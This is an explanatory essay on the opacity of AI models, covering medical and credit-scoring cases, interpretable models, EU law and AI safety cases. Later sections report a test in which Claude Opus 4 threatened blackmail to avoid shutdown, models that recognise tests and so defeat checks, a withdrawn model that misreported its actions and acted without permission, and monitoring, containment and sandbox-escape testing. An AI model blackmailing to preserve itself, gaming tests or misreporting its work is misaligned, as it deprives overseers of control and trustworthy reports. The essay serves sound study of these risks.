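Testing is often better than inspecting a model's workings for finding ordinary weaknesses. Testing the pneumonia network on blurred images shows whether it can cope with them, which nobody could reliably predict from its weights. Tests also give a measured failure rate, which an inspection that finds nothing wrong usually doesn't provide.

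Planted faults, like the one Anthropic's auditing teams looked for, could supply such a number. But even if she found 30 out of 30, she could still be missing almost one in ten faults of that kind, by the 3/n rule.

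## When is opacity a flaw?

Critics complain that opacity hides errors. A dangerous fault is sometimes obvious in a model that people can read, but neither testing nor inspection is certain to catch one in an opaque model. Critics also complain that opacity deprives people of reasons for decisions about their lives, and that organisations often choose opaque models when they don't have to.

### A rule about asthma

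In the mid-1990s, American researchers trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients to predict each patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted facts. The researchers still decided not to try the network on patients.

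*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) compares a neural network with a less accurate model, made of readable rules, that was trained on the same data. The rule-based model learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but they told the researchers that the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics died less often than other patients because hospitals treated them so quickly and aggressively, often in intensive care. The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern, so it might have advised hospitals to send asthmatics home.

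Its accuracy could not reveal the danger, because the patients in the test had received the same care as those in the training data. Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20 per cent would die at home. The hospital needs the second figure, but its records contain only the first. A common measure of error is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting a death as 1 and a survival as 0. For the asthmatics in the records, the two predictions give these errors:

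Predict 0.05: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475
Predict 0.20: 0.05 × 0.80² + 0.95 × 0.20² = 0.0700

The prediction that would put asthmatics at risk therefore scores better on the test. If a hospital acted on that prediction and sent 1,000 asthmatics home, about 200 would die instead of 50. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not help.

Defenders of black boxes can reply that opacity did not cause this error. The readable rules and the logistic regression contained it too, and Caruana says that "the problem is in the data". The researchers also knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without asthmatics. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, they rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if hospitals also treated pregnant women more aggressively.

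That worry turned out to be reasonable. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on 9,847 patients from the original project. It adds up a separate term for each of 46 facts and for ten pairs of facts:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + ten terms for pairs

Anyone can graph each f to see how that fact affects the score. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, but also that chest pain and chronic lung disease appeared to lower the risk. Caruana adds heart disease. He thinks the old network had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease too, although the readable rules of the 1990s mentioned neither. Reading one model is therefore an unreliable way to find out what another has learned.

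A readable model also needs a reader who can recognise a mistake. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a similar model's predicted risk of death rises by 4.89 per cent between the ages of 86 and 87. The researchers smoothed out the jump by hand, but they note that finding the true effect of age would take further causal experiments. The asthma pattern is not always a mistake either. Caruana points out that an insurer wanting to know how many patients will survive under existing care should leave it in.

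The researchers could also have found the asthma pattern without reading the network. They could have entered each patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the predicted risks. Testing all 46 facts this way takes 46 comparisons per patient, and there are only 1,035 pairs of facts to vary together. The complaint that opacity hides errors is therefore weaker for a network with a few dozen meaningful inputs than for one that takes X-rays, where a single pixel means little on its own and nobody has a list of features to vary.

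### What does a bank owe the person it refuses?

Müller (2025) argues in *Deep opacity in AI* that we worry about opacity because we expect people to justify their decisions. An applicant who asks why a bank refused him a loan wants the reasons that justify the refusal as well as its causes. "Your postcode raised your score" might be a completely faithful explanation of the refusal without justifying it.

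Müller calls opacity *shallow* if a bank could find out why its system refused an applicant but doesn't tell him, *standard* if the bank's own experts don't know, and *deep* if even experts could not possibly know. His example of deep opacity is whether a set of personal data is anonymous, which depends on what other data someone may one day combine it with. Nobody can tell a customer everything his data might reveal, so he can't give fully informed consent to its use, even if the bank scores him with a simple formula.

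Müller thinks people should be able to justify their decisions, including those they make with the help of AI, to an extent that depends on the stakes. He does not ask for complete transparency. Even without understanding its network, the bank can justify using it by showing that the scores have predicted defaults well, but this gives the applicant nothing to contest. If the applicant knew which facts had counted against him, he could correct a wrong figure or object that his address should not matter.

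Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of the decision. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness. The organisation that made the decision must provide the explanation, but it doesn't have to explain the model's weights.

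It is less clear when this right begins. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending law. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the provisions the EU did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026. On that reading, the applicant already has the right. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so the bank could argue that its system won't legally count as high-risk until December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also mentions a grace period for systems already on the market. Until a court or regulator settles the question, the applicant would be unwise to rely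 on Article 86 alone.

He may do better under the EU's older data protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. It held that people in that position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Giving them a complex formula would not be enough, but telling them how far different data would have changed the result might be. A bank can find that out by rerunning an opaque network with different inputs.

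### Does an important decision need a black box?

If a readable model would do the job equally well, the bank has chosen to leave the applicant without reasons. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks a readable model often would. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily comes at the expense of interpretability. She also thinks it is a mistake to build a black box and then explain it with a second, simpler model. If the simpler model agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, its explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the people affected can't tell which cases those are.

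Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A program called CORELS found a much shorter model for predicting an arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
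3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, both had similar rates of correct and false predictions. The short model also leaves less room for typing errors. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, independently of each other, the chance of at least one error is

COMPAS: 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73
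CORELS: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03

This is strong evidence against COMPAS, but it reveals little about neural networks. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and that people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. Her work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid is more relevant. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms her team tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated.

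Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation for such results in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. When the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and income, many different models may be almost equally accurate, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one is readable. They accept that neural networks have the advantage with images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself, but argue that researchers can make such networks interpretable without losing accuracy. However, they use "interpretable" in a different sense for these networks. An image classifier may count as interpretable if it shows which part of a known picture a new one resembles, even though nobody can follow the whole calculation.

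Other studies give Rudin qualified support. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. In medicine, the missing few per cent could matter a great deal. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two comparisons. In one, Johansson and colleagues found that opaque models had a limited accuracy advantage on 16 pharmaceutical tasks. The other, on public policy, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

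Newer research has not settled whether interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its interpretable neural network matched the black boxes tested on two datasets but did worse than some of its rivals on another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods with each other, but not with black boxes, on 216 real-world tabular datasets. It found that the methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still describes accuracy and interpretability as generally moving in opposite directions.

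The pneumonia data shows how easy it is to overstate either side's case. On the records Caruana and colleagues used in 2015, their readable model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. But the network's largest lead in the 1990s, 0.86 to 0.77, was on different records, so the 2015 result doesn't show that a readable model would have matched the network there.

No interpretable language model performs nearly as well as a modern chatbot. A bank, however, works mostly with tables, where the evidence favours Rudin. She suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also suggests, more modestly, that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A bank would then have to try an interpretable model before claiming that it needed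 an opaque one. Rudin admits that building a good interpretable model can take a lot of expertise and computing, and that too broad a ban could discourage companies from useful work.

### Who benefits from secrecy?

Rudin also points to a financial motive, since a company would struggle to charge for a three-rule model that anyone could copy. In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (June 2026), the law professor Ignacio Cofone makes a broader argument about institutions. Like Burrell, he distinguishes between opacity caused by technical complexity, lack of expertise and deliberate secrecy, and he considers secrecy the most consequential.

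His main case is nH Predict, a program that the American insurer UnitedHealth used to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of its predictions. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after the program came into use. The company resisted disclosure for years until, in March 2026, a federal court ordered it to produce internal documents.

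According to the lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to fewer than 200 appeals, of which about 180 would succeed. The unappealed refusals may have been wrong less often, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But if even one in ten of them was wrong, nearly 10,000 patients would have been wrongly denied care.

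The company could have published all these figures without explaining its model. Cofone therefore rejects complexity as an excuse for withholding them. He proposes that the public see how often a system refuses people in different groups, that regulators get detailed validation studies, and that auditors examine the code under confidentiality agreements.

Institutions reply that people could game a system if they knew how it worked, as applicants might with a bank's scoring rule. Cofone answers that this is possible only if people can easily meet the criteria without becoming better candidates. An applicant who pays his bills on time for years to raise his score has become a better risk. The bank has a stronger case for secrecy if its model favours people who apply before noon, since anyone could start doing that, but the time of day would also be a poor reason to refuse someone a loan.

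### Is the mystery good publicity?

Technology companies may also benefit from talking about how little they understand their AI systems. Salvaggio (2025) argues in *The Black Box Myth* that talk of black boxes makes these systems seem more mysterious and impressive than they are. He thinks that without this awe, a product its makers could not control would look shoddy.

Salvaggio discusses a test in which Anthropic told its model Claude Opus 4 that an engineer planned to shut it down, and let it discover that the engineer was apparently having an affair. The model threatened blackmail in 84 per cent of its responses. The scenario had left it little choice except blackmail or accepting the shutdown. Salvaggio says that the model simply continued the kind of story it was given, though news reports presented the result as a glimpse into a mysterious mind.

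He also distinguishes interpretability from transparency. Nobody can yet fully explain how a network's weights produce its answers, but a company knows what standing instructions it gave the model and how it chose the training data, and it can publish both whenever it likes. Alondra Nelson, a scholar of science and technology policy, made a similar point in a 2026 talk, according to the forum post *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message*. She argued that AI companies blur the distinction between what nobody can know and what they choose not to reveal, such as the results of their own safety tests.

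This criticism is convincing where a company withholds something it knows, but it is weaker as an account of the models themselves. Salvaggio writes that what is most common in the training data is also most common in a model's text, but that would not explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku named Sacramento when researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Texas" with that of "California". Salvaggio accepts that some of the mystery is real, and companies can profit from a real mystery too.

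### Is human judgement any clearer?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between a human surgeon who cured 80 per cent of patients and an AI surgeon that cured 90 per cent but couldn't explain how it worked. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. The essay *All Boxes Are Black* quotes the question in full.

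Rudin and colleagues reply that the dilemma disappears once someone builds an interpretable robotic surgeon. That doesn't help a patient who needs an operation before then. If the figures are right, he has good reason to choose the AI, because it would cure ten more out of every 100 patients.

But the example assumes evidence that is often missing. A cure rate measures what happens when the surgeon operates, while the pneumonia network's score measured how well it predicted deaths among patients whose treatment doctors had already chosen. An average can also hide a group that does badly. Suppose the AI cures 96.7 per cent of most patients but only 30 per cent of the one in ten with a certain condition:

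0.9 × 96.7 + 0.1 × 30 ≈ 90

If the human surgeon cures 80 per cent of patients, with or without that condition, those who have it should choose her. The hospital can only warn them if somebody has compared results for that group.

Hinton's question also raises the point that human experts cannot fully explain themselves. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people apply a double standard by expecting more transparency from algorithms than humans can provide. We accept a judge's reasons in ordinary language and don't ask what her neurons were doing. Zerilli and his colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should be of the same kind.

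This is a good objection to anyone who demands a complete account of a network, but it doesn't answer the loan applicant's complaint, because he is asking for ordinary reasons. A loan officer may be mistaken about her own motives, but the applicant can question her and tell her something she didn't know. If she says that his income is too low, her manager can check whether she has lent to others who earn the same.

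People's mistakes also vary more than those of copies of one program. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the applicants who would repay a loan. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five refuse a given applicant who would repay is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same network, it is 1 in 10. Real loan officers share some prejudices, so the true difference would be smaller.

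The network is easier to examine than the officer in one respect. A regulator can rerun the network with only the address changed, but an officer may answer differently if she knows someone is testing her.

*All Boxes Are Black* goes further than Zerilli and colleagues, arguing that everything we deal with is a black box, including other people, since nobody can know how a thing would respond in every possible situation. That may be so, but partial knowledge can still be enough. The doctors did not understand everything about pneumonia, but they knew enough about asthma to see that the rule was dangerous.

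### Medicines and intellectual debt

Peter Wang, then head of the software company Anaconda, replied to Hinton that we already accept black boxes whenever we take a pill. Doctors prescribe modafinil to keep people awake, although its mechanism is unknown, according to its leaflet. Chemists made aspirin in 1897, but scientists didn't work out how it relieves pain until many decades later.

Before regulators approve a new drug, however, its makers usually have to compare it with a placebo or another treatment in a trial that assigns patients to each at random. This lets them measure what the drug does, which the pneumonia researchers could not learn from old records. Doctors also report side effects after a drug goes on sale, and regulators can withdraw it. An opaque model that had passed a comparable trial and was monitored as closely would deserve similar trust, but many models have passed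 only a test on past data.

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain says we take on "intellectual debt" when we use an answer now and leave the explanation for later. This debt can be worth having, and he thinks it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But machine learning makes it easy to take on this debt in almost any field, and Zittrain expects the debts to compound when systems interact.

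Medicines illustrate the problem on a small scale. Twenty drugs form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations of two or more. A pharmacologist who knows that two drugs both thin the blood can predict without testing that the combination will be dangerous. If she doesn't know how they work, she has to test the combination or wait for patients to get hurt.

Computer systems can interact without anyone having planned it. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen heard that the cheapest new-looking offer for an ordinary book about flies on Amazon was more than $1.7 million. One seller was setting its price each day at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the rival charged 1.27059 times the first seller's price. Each full round therefore multiplied the price by

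0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book reaches $1.7 million after about 41 rounds. Each rule was simple and made some sense on its own, so opacity did not cause the failure. But Eisen could work out both rules from a few days of prices, which he could hardly have done if each seller had used a network with thousands of inputs.

A bank's credit scores can spread in the same way if landlords and insurers use them to train their own networks. If the bank later finds that it has been scoring self-employed people too harshly, it can correct its network, but the others will keep using what they learned from the old scores.

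## What does epistemic humility require when a model cannot be fully inspected?

A bank that has corrected one fault in its network may not know what other faults remain. Epistemic humility means recognising such limits and letting them govern what one claims and does. In *Intellectual Humility: Owning Our Limitations* (2017), the philosophers Dennis Whitcomb, Heather Battaly, Jason Baehr and Daniel Howard-Snyder describe intellectual humility as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them, which means admitting them, caring about them and acting accordingly. A developer who admits in a report that "we do not fully understand this model" but then proceeds as if she understood it has not owned the limitation.

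Epistemic humility requires asking which claims or decisions are affected by each limit on our understanding of a model. It does not require suspending all judgement. Suppose a network has read 3,000 X-rays without a mistake, and a hospital refuses to say whether the network is any better than guessing because nobody can explain how it works. The hospital is ignoring something it knows. It also still has to decide who will read tomorrow's X-rays, and leaving them to an overworked radiologist has consequences too.

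### What does a successful demonstration show?

The simplest duty is to match each claim to the evidence for it. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that interpretability researchers objected and one of the firm's partners eventually conceded that the claim was untrue. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it. A minister who believed the claim might drop a rule meant to deal with opacity, but would have no reason to if told only that researchers can identify some of the concepts in some models.

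The same supplement describes a success. In late 2024, many language models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, asked a small model the question and looked at which of its internal values were most active. Some of these usually responded to the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those values, the model gave the right answer.

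Yudkowsky applauded because he had never before seen anyone debug a language model's thought directly, but he noted that such a fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. The demonstration is evidence that those values contributed to that error in that model. It doesn't show how the model compares numbers in general, so a company that wants to use the model on invoices still has to test it on them.

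People should be as wary of a satisfying explanation as of having none, because they usually keep looking when they have no explanation but are tempted to stop when they find a neat one. The question about 9.9 and 9.11 has only two likely answers, so almost any disturbance might have flipped the model's answer. An engineer who wants to rely on the Bible-verse explanation should therefore also suppress random sets of equally active values. If the model also answered correctly in 40 out of 100 of these random tests, the explanation would have little support. If it never did, she could take the explanation more seriously.

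Even then, she should not suppress those values everywhere. In software, version 9.11 is newer than version 9.9, and the model might need some of the same values to get this right. If she isn't sure she knows everything those values do, she will test the repair on dates and version numbers before installing it.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no fault is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found one. Let p be the probability of a fault before the search, and d the probability that the search would detect the fault if there was one. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of a fault after a clean result is

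p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI agent has a hidden tendency to misuse money, and will give the agent access to the payment system only if that chance is below 1 per cent.

| Chance that the search detects the fault | Chance of a fault after a clean search |
|:---:|:---:|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

If the company assumes there are no faults because it found none, it will grant access in all three cases. If it does the calculation, it will grant access only in the third, and in the other two it will look further or set a low spending limit. In practice, it can only estimate the detection rate, for instance by planting faults and counting how many it finds.

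A search that finds no fault never makes a fault more likely, so it is a mistake to treat a lack of evidence for deception as a sign of especially clever deception. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's outward behaviour to asking a man whether he is a terrorist, which has some use but is obviously unreliable. He also observed that opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence of dangers such as deception, and he sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments for them compelling and with people who did not.

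Engineers sometimes guard against a possible cause of failure just because they can't rule it out. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, takes the example of air crash investigations from George Smith, a philosopher who also worked as a specialist in turbine failures. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a type of valve will cause another crash, at a total cost of $500 million. Replacing the valve is then worth up to $5 million, even though the valve is probably harmless. Without such an estimate, the principle would demand too much, because nobody can rule out every possible cause.

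### Checks that fail together

Since every check misses something, people who cannot inspect a model completely should combine checks that fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer has three tests, each of which misses 10 per cent of serious faults. If they fail independently, all three miss the same fault only once in 1,000 cases:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But if the model behaved well in half of those misses because it recognised that it was being tested, and this defeats all three tests at once, at least 5 per cent of faults escape them all. That is fifty times as many as would escape if the tests missed faults independently.

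This changes which test the developer should add next. A fourth test of the same kind would still miss that 5 per cent. A check that misses half of all faults, such as a search of the records of real use, looks worse on its own, but it would reduce the figure to about 2.5 per cent if its failures are unrelated to those of the other tests.

### One model, two uses

All these checks can still miss a fault, so the last duty is to prefer uses in which people can notice and undo errors.

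Suppose a hospital receives 2,000 referral letters a week from family doctors. A language model marks each letter "appointment" or "no appointment". In a test on 3,000 letters, it never wrongly denied a patient an appointment, so by the 3/n rule the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1 per cent. The hospital is considering two ways to use the model.

In the first case, a nurse reads every letter and corrects the model's mark before the hospital acts on it. She catches 95 per cent of the model's mistakes. In the second case, the hospital automatically files every letter marked "no appointment" unread.

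Now suppose the bound turns out to be wrong. A new group of doctors starts writing letters in a different style from those in the test, and the failure rate rises to 1 per cent. In a year of 50 working weeks, the results are roughly these:

| True failure rate | Model's mistakes in a full year | Patients affected if the nurse checks | Patients affected if nobody checks |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
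| 0.1% | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1, if the hospital stops after a week | 1,000 |

At the higher rate, the nurse finds about 19 mistakes in the first week, compared with the two at most that the hospital expected. The hospital can then switch the model off after about one patient has been affected. Without the nurse, the hospital may learn of the problem only when patients return sicker, and even then it may not connect their return with the model.

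The test record is the same for both uses. The first is consistent with epistemic humility because, if the hospital is wrong about the failure rate, it can find out with little harm done. In the second, patients' safety depends entirely on the bound being right, and the hospital has no way of discovering that it is wrong. This is a strong but not conclusive reason to forbid the second use. If the letters would otherwise go unread for four months, and the delay would harm more patients than the model would, unchecked filing might be the better choice.

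The hospital can often avoid having to choose. It could keep the filed letters and have a nurse read a random 100 of them each week. If one filed letter in a hundred was a mistake, the chance that she would find at least one within four weeks is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

A nurse checking the model's letters would still have to read them properly. After seeing it get hundreds right in a row, she may begin to agree with it out of habit. The hospital could measure this by adding a few deliberate errors and counting how many she catches.

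The hospital can switch the model off only if its staff can still do the work. Schliesser worries that the skills needed when such systems fail will become scarce as people practise them less. A reader of his essay, D. S. Battistoli, suggested that the only real protection might be a complete parallel organisation of people ready to take over. Few hospitals could afford that, but nurses could keep sorting some of the letters without the model.

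### Why do people draw opposite policies from the same ignorance?

Amodei, Soares and Yudkowsky agree that nobody understands today's most capable models well. They disagree about what to do, because any policy also depends on assumptions about how much time there is, how great the danger is, and what governments and companies can achieve.

Amodei wants to speed up interpretability research so that it matures before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He also wants companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. Like Ball, he is wary of overly demanding laws. He thinks it would make no sense yet to mandate the equivalent of a brain scan for AI, since it isn't clear what such a law would require.

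His policy also assumes that nobody can stop the technology, though people can influence the order in which things happen, and that interpretability can mature in time. His own dates make the second assumption doubtful. In 2025 he bet strongly that a reliable scan would exist within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), but he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability, but by his dates the gap would be at least three years.

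Amodei can reply that partial progress also helps. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, well before anyone had a complete scan. By December 2026 he had also presented legislative proposals on the pace of AI development, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), so he no longer relies only on interpretability advancing fast enough.

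Soares and Yudkowsky draw a more drastic conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. The book's *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* argues that intelligence can be understood in principle, partly because past claims that science could never explain something have a poor record. Soares and Yudkowsky object to building superhuman AI before people understand how intelligence works.

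Soares and Yudkowsky guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be. If researchers' understanding doubled every year, it would grow fiftyfold in about 5.6 years and 5,000-fold in about 12.3. Amodei's estimate of five to ten years is fairly close, so the two sides may disagree more about what to do in the meantime than about how little we know. However, Soares and Yudkowsky expect each new generation of models to be much more complex, so the field might double its understanding and still fall further behind.

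The case for halting the development of superhuman AI also assumes that a mistake would affect everyone, with no chance to notice it and recover, and that governments can enforce the halt. If developers could catch and correct failures at each stage, ignorance of how the models work would not by itself justify stopping. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that better inspection would be enough, because people who could read an AI's thoughts still might not know how to change its aims.

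Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West argue for a third policy in a 2026 editorial in *Science*. According to Pettersen's *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), they say that time is running out to keep AI intelligible to people, and they want sustained efforts to do so. According to TechRadar, they suggest that AI systems that help develop other AI systems should also produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine.

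Horvitz and West also describe *interactional opacity*, in which AI systems' communication with each other remains coherent but becomes hard for people to follow. For example, a shop's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent might exchange thousands of messages and gradually shorten "deliver half now and half on Friday" to "K7". An auditor who understood each agent on the first day would not know what "K7" meant a month later. Horvitz and West want developers to encourage forms of communication that people can understand.

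This policy assumes that developers can preserve intelligibility without making sacrifices they would refuse, and that the explanations will be faithful. The second assumption is uncertain, since models already produce false explanations of how they do arithmetic. Requiring the agents to write full sentences would at least make the auditor's work easier, though she would still have to compare what they wrote with what they delivered.

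Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think that safety should not depend on mechanistic explanations. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that people are unlikely to reduce a system as complex as a large network to mechanisms simple enough to understand. They prefer to work from the top down, starting with a model's overall behaviour and patterns spread over many neurons. A developer who followed their advice could study lying without first identifying the complete circuit behind it. She might look for a pattern that distinguishes honest from dishonest answers, and test what happens when she strengthens or weakens it.

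They also assume that such methods can control a model well enough without explaining its parts. Google DeepMind's probes for harmful prompts give this some support. But top-down methods like these probes may miss a fault that nobody has thought to look for. The argument is a better reason not to rely on mechanistic interpretability alone than to abandon it.

Schliesser is less concerned with catastrophe than with ordinary organisations that have to live with opacity. He thinks attention to existential risk obscures these less dramatic problems. When an aircraft crashes, investigators read its flight recorders and may reassemble the wreckage. When a decision that involved a language model goes wrong, investigators may be able to show that the model's output contributed but not which instructions or internal states produced it, so people learn less from each failure.

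Schliesser does not propose a detailed policy, and says he isn't presenting aviation safety as the right example to follow. But he finds it remarkable that no institutions exist or are planned to manage these drawbacks. The argument that governments should create them assumes that companies will not deal with the problem themselves. Schliesser thinks companies have little incentive to consider the drawbacks of their products. Battistoli replied that the makers of language models are among their first users, and so may discover the drawbacks early. That is true of faults that affect programmers, but a company is unlikely to learn from its own use what happens when a benefits agency uses its model.

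### What can a safety case say about a model nobody understands?

Safety engineers organise arguments under uncertainty using *safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) similarly defines them as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

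OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea before deployment. It states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

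The guidelines don't depend on a complete explanation of the model. Suppose the safety case has to show that no agent will reach the internet during training. Its writers could argue that the agent won't try, but to be sure of that they would need to know its aims. They could argue instead that it would fail, because its *sandbox*, the closed environment it runs in, has no connection to the internet. Engineers can inspect the sandbox even though they can't fully inspect the agent. OpenAI asks for containment, monitoring, and training that discourages misbehaviour, so that each can compensate for failures of the others.

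The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports some recommendations that reflect the duties described above. OpenAI says developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds beyond which a run may not continue. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions there. This helps the reasoning remain evidence separate from the model's behaviour. OpenAI also recommends storing records of what agents do that nobody can alter. These records are something like the flight recorder whose absence Schliesser had noted three months earlier, though they capture an agent's words and actions rather than their internal causes.

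*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's internal procedure. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case for a training run, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, such as the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, OpenAI must begin a prepared plan to pause all affected runs. After a serious incident, researchers look for its cause by experimenting on the training process, and OpenAI publishes the findings.

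The dissenting report is a sensible guard against accepting explanations too easily. But its author works for the same company as the people whose argument she criticises, and may share their assumptions. Bu also reports that the monitors have to catch known types of misbehaviour. For unknown types, the safety case has to rely more heavily on containment.

False alarms also limit monitoring in practice. Suppose 100 out of a million agent records contain serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It raises 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. OpenAI wants training to pause automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. That is workable only if such alerts are few, so how the system ranks alerts matters a great deal.

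On the same day, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without the user's permission. OpenAI did not need to explain these faults to decide to withhold the model. An observed fault can be enough to stop a release, but justifying a release takes more than a failure to find faults. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the safety-case plan would be sufficient, but thinks it would be a very large improvement if OpenAI really carried it out.

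### What has changed since September?

OpenAI's original guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes protections that continue into deployment. In it, OpenAI states that it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm. The company therefore trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal use in which they have tools. It also tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a demanding test, but a more capable model might find a way out that those models missed.

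Outsiders have also begun to take part. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments will complement its safety cases. Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it in internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

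Apollo's reports will also list the questions it could not assess, so readers can tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look.

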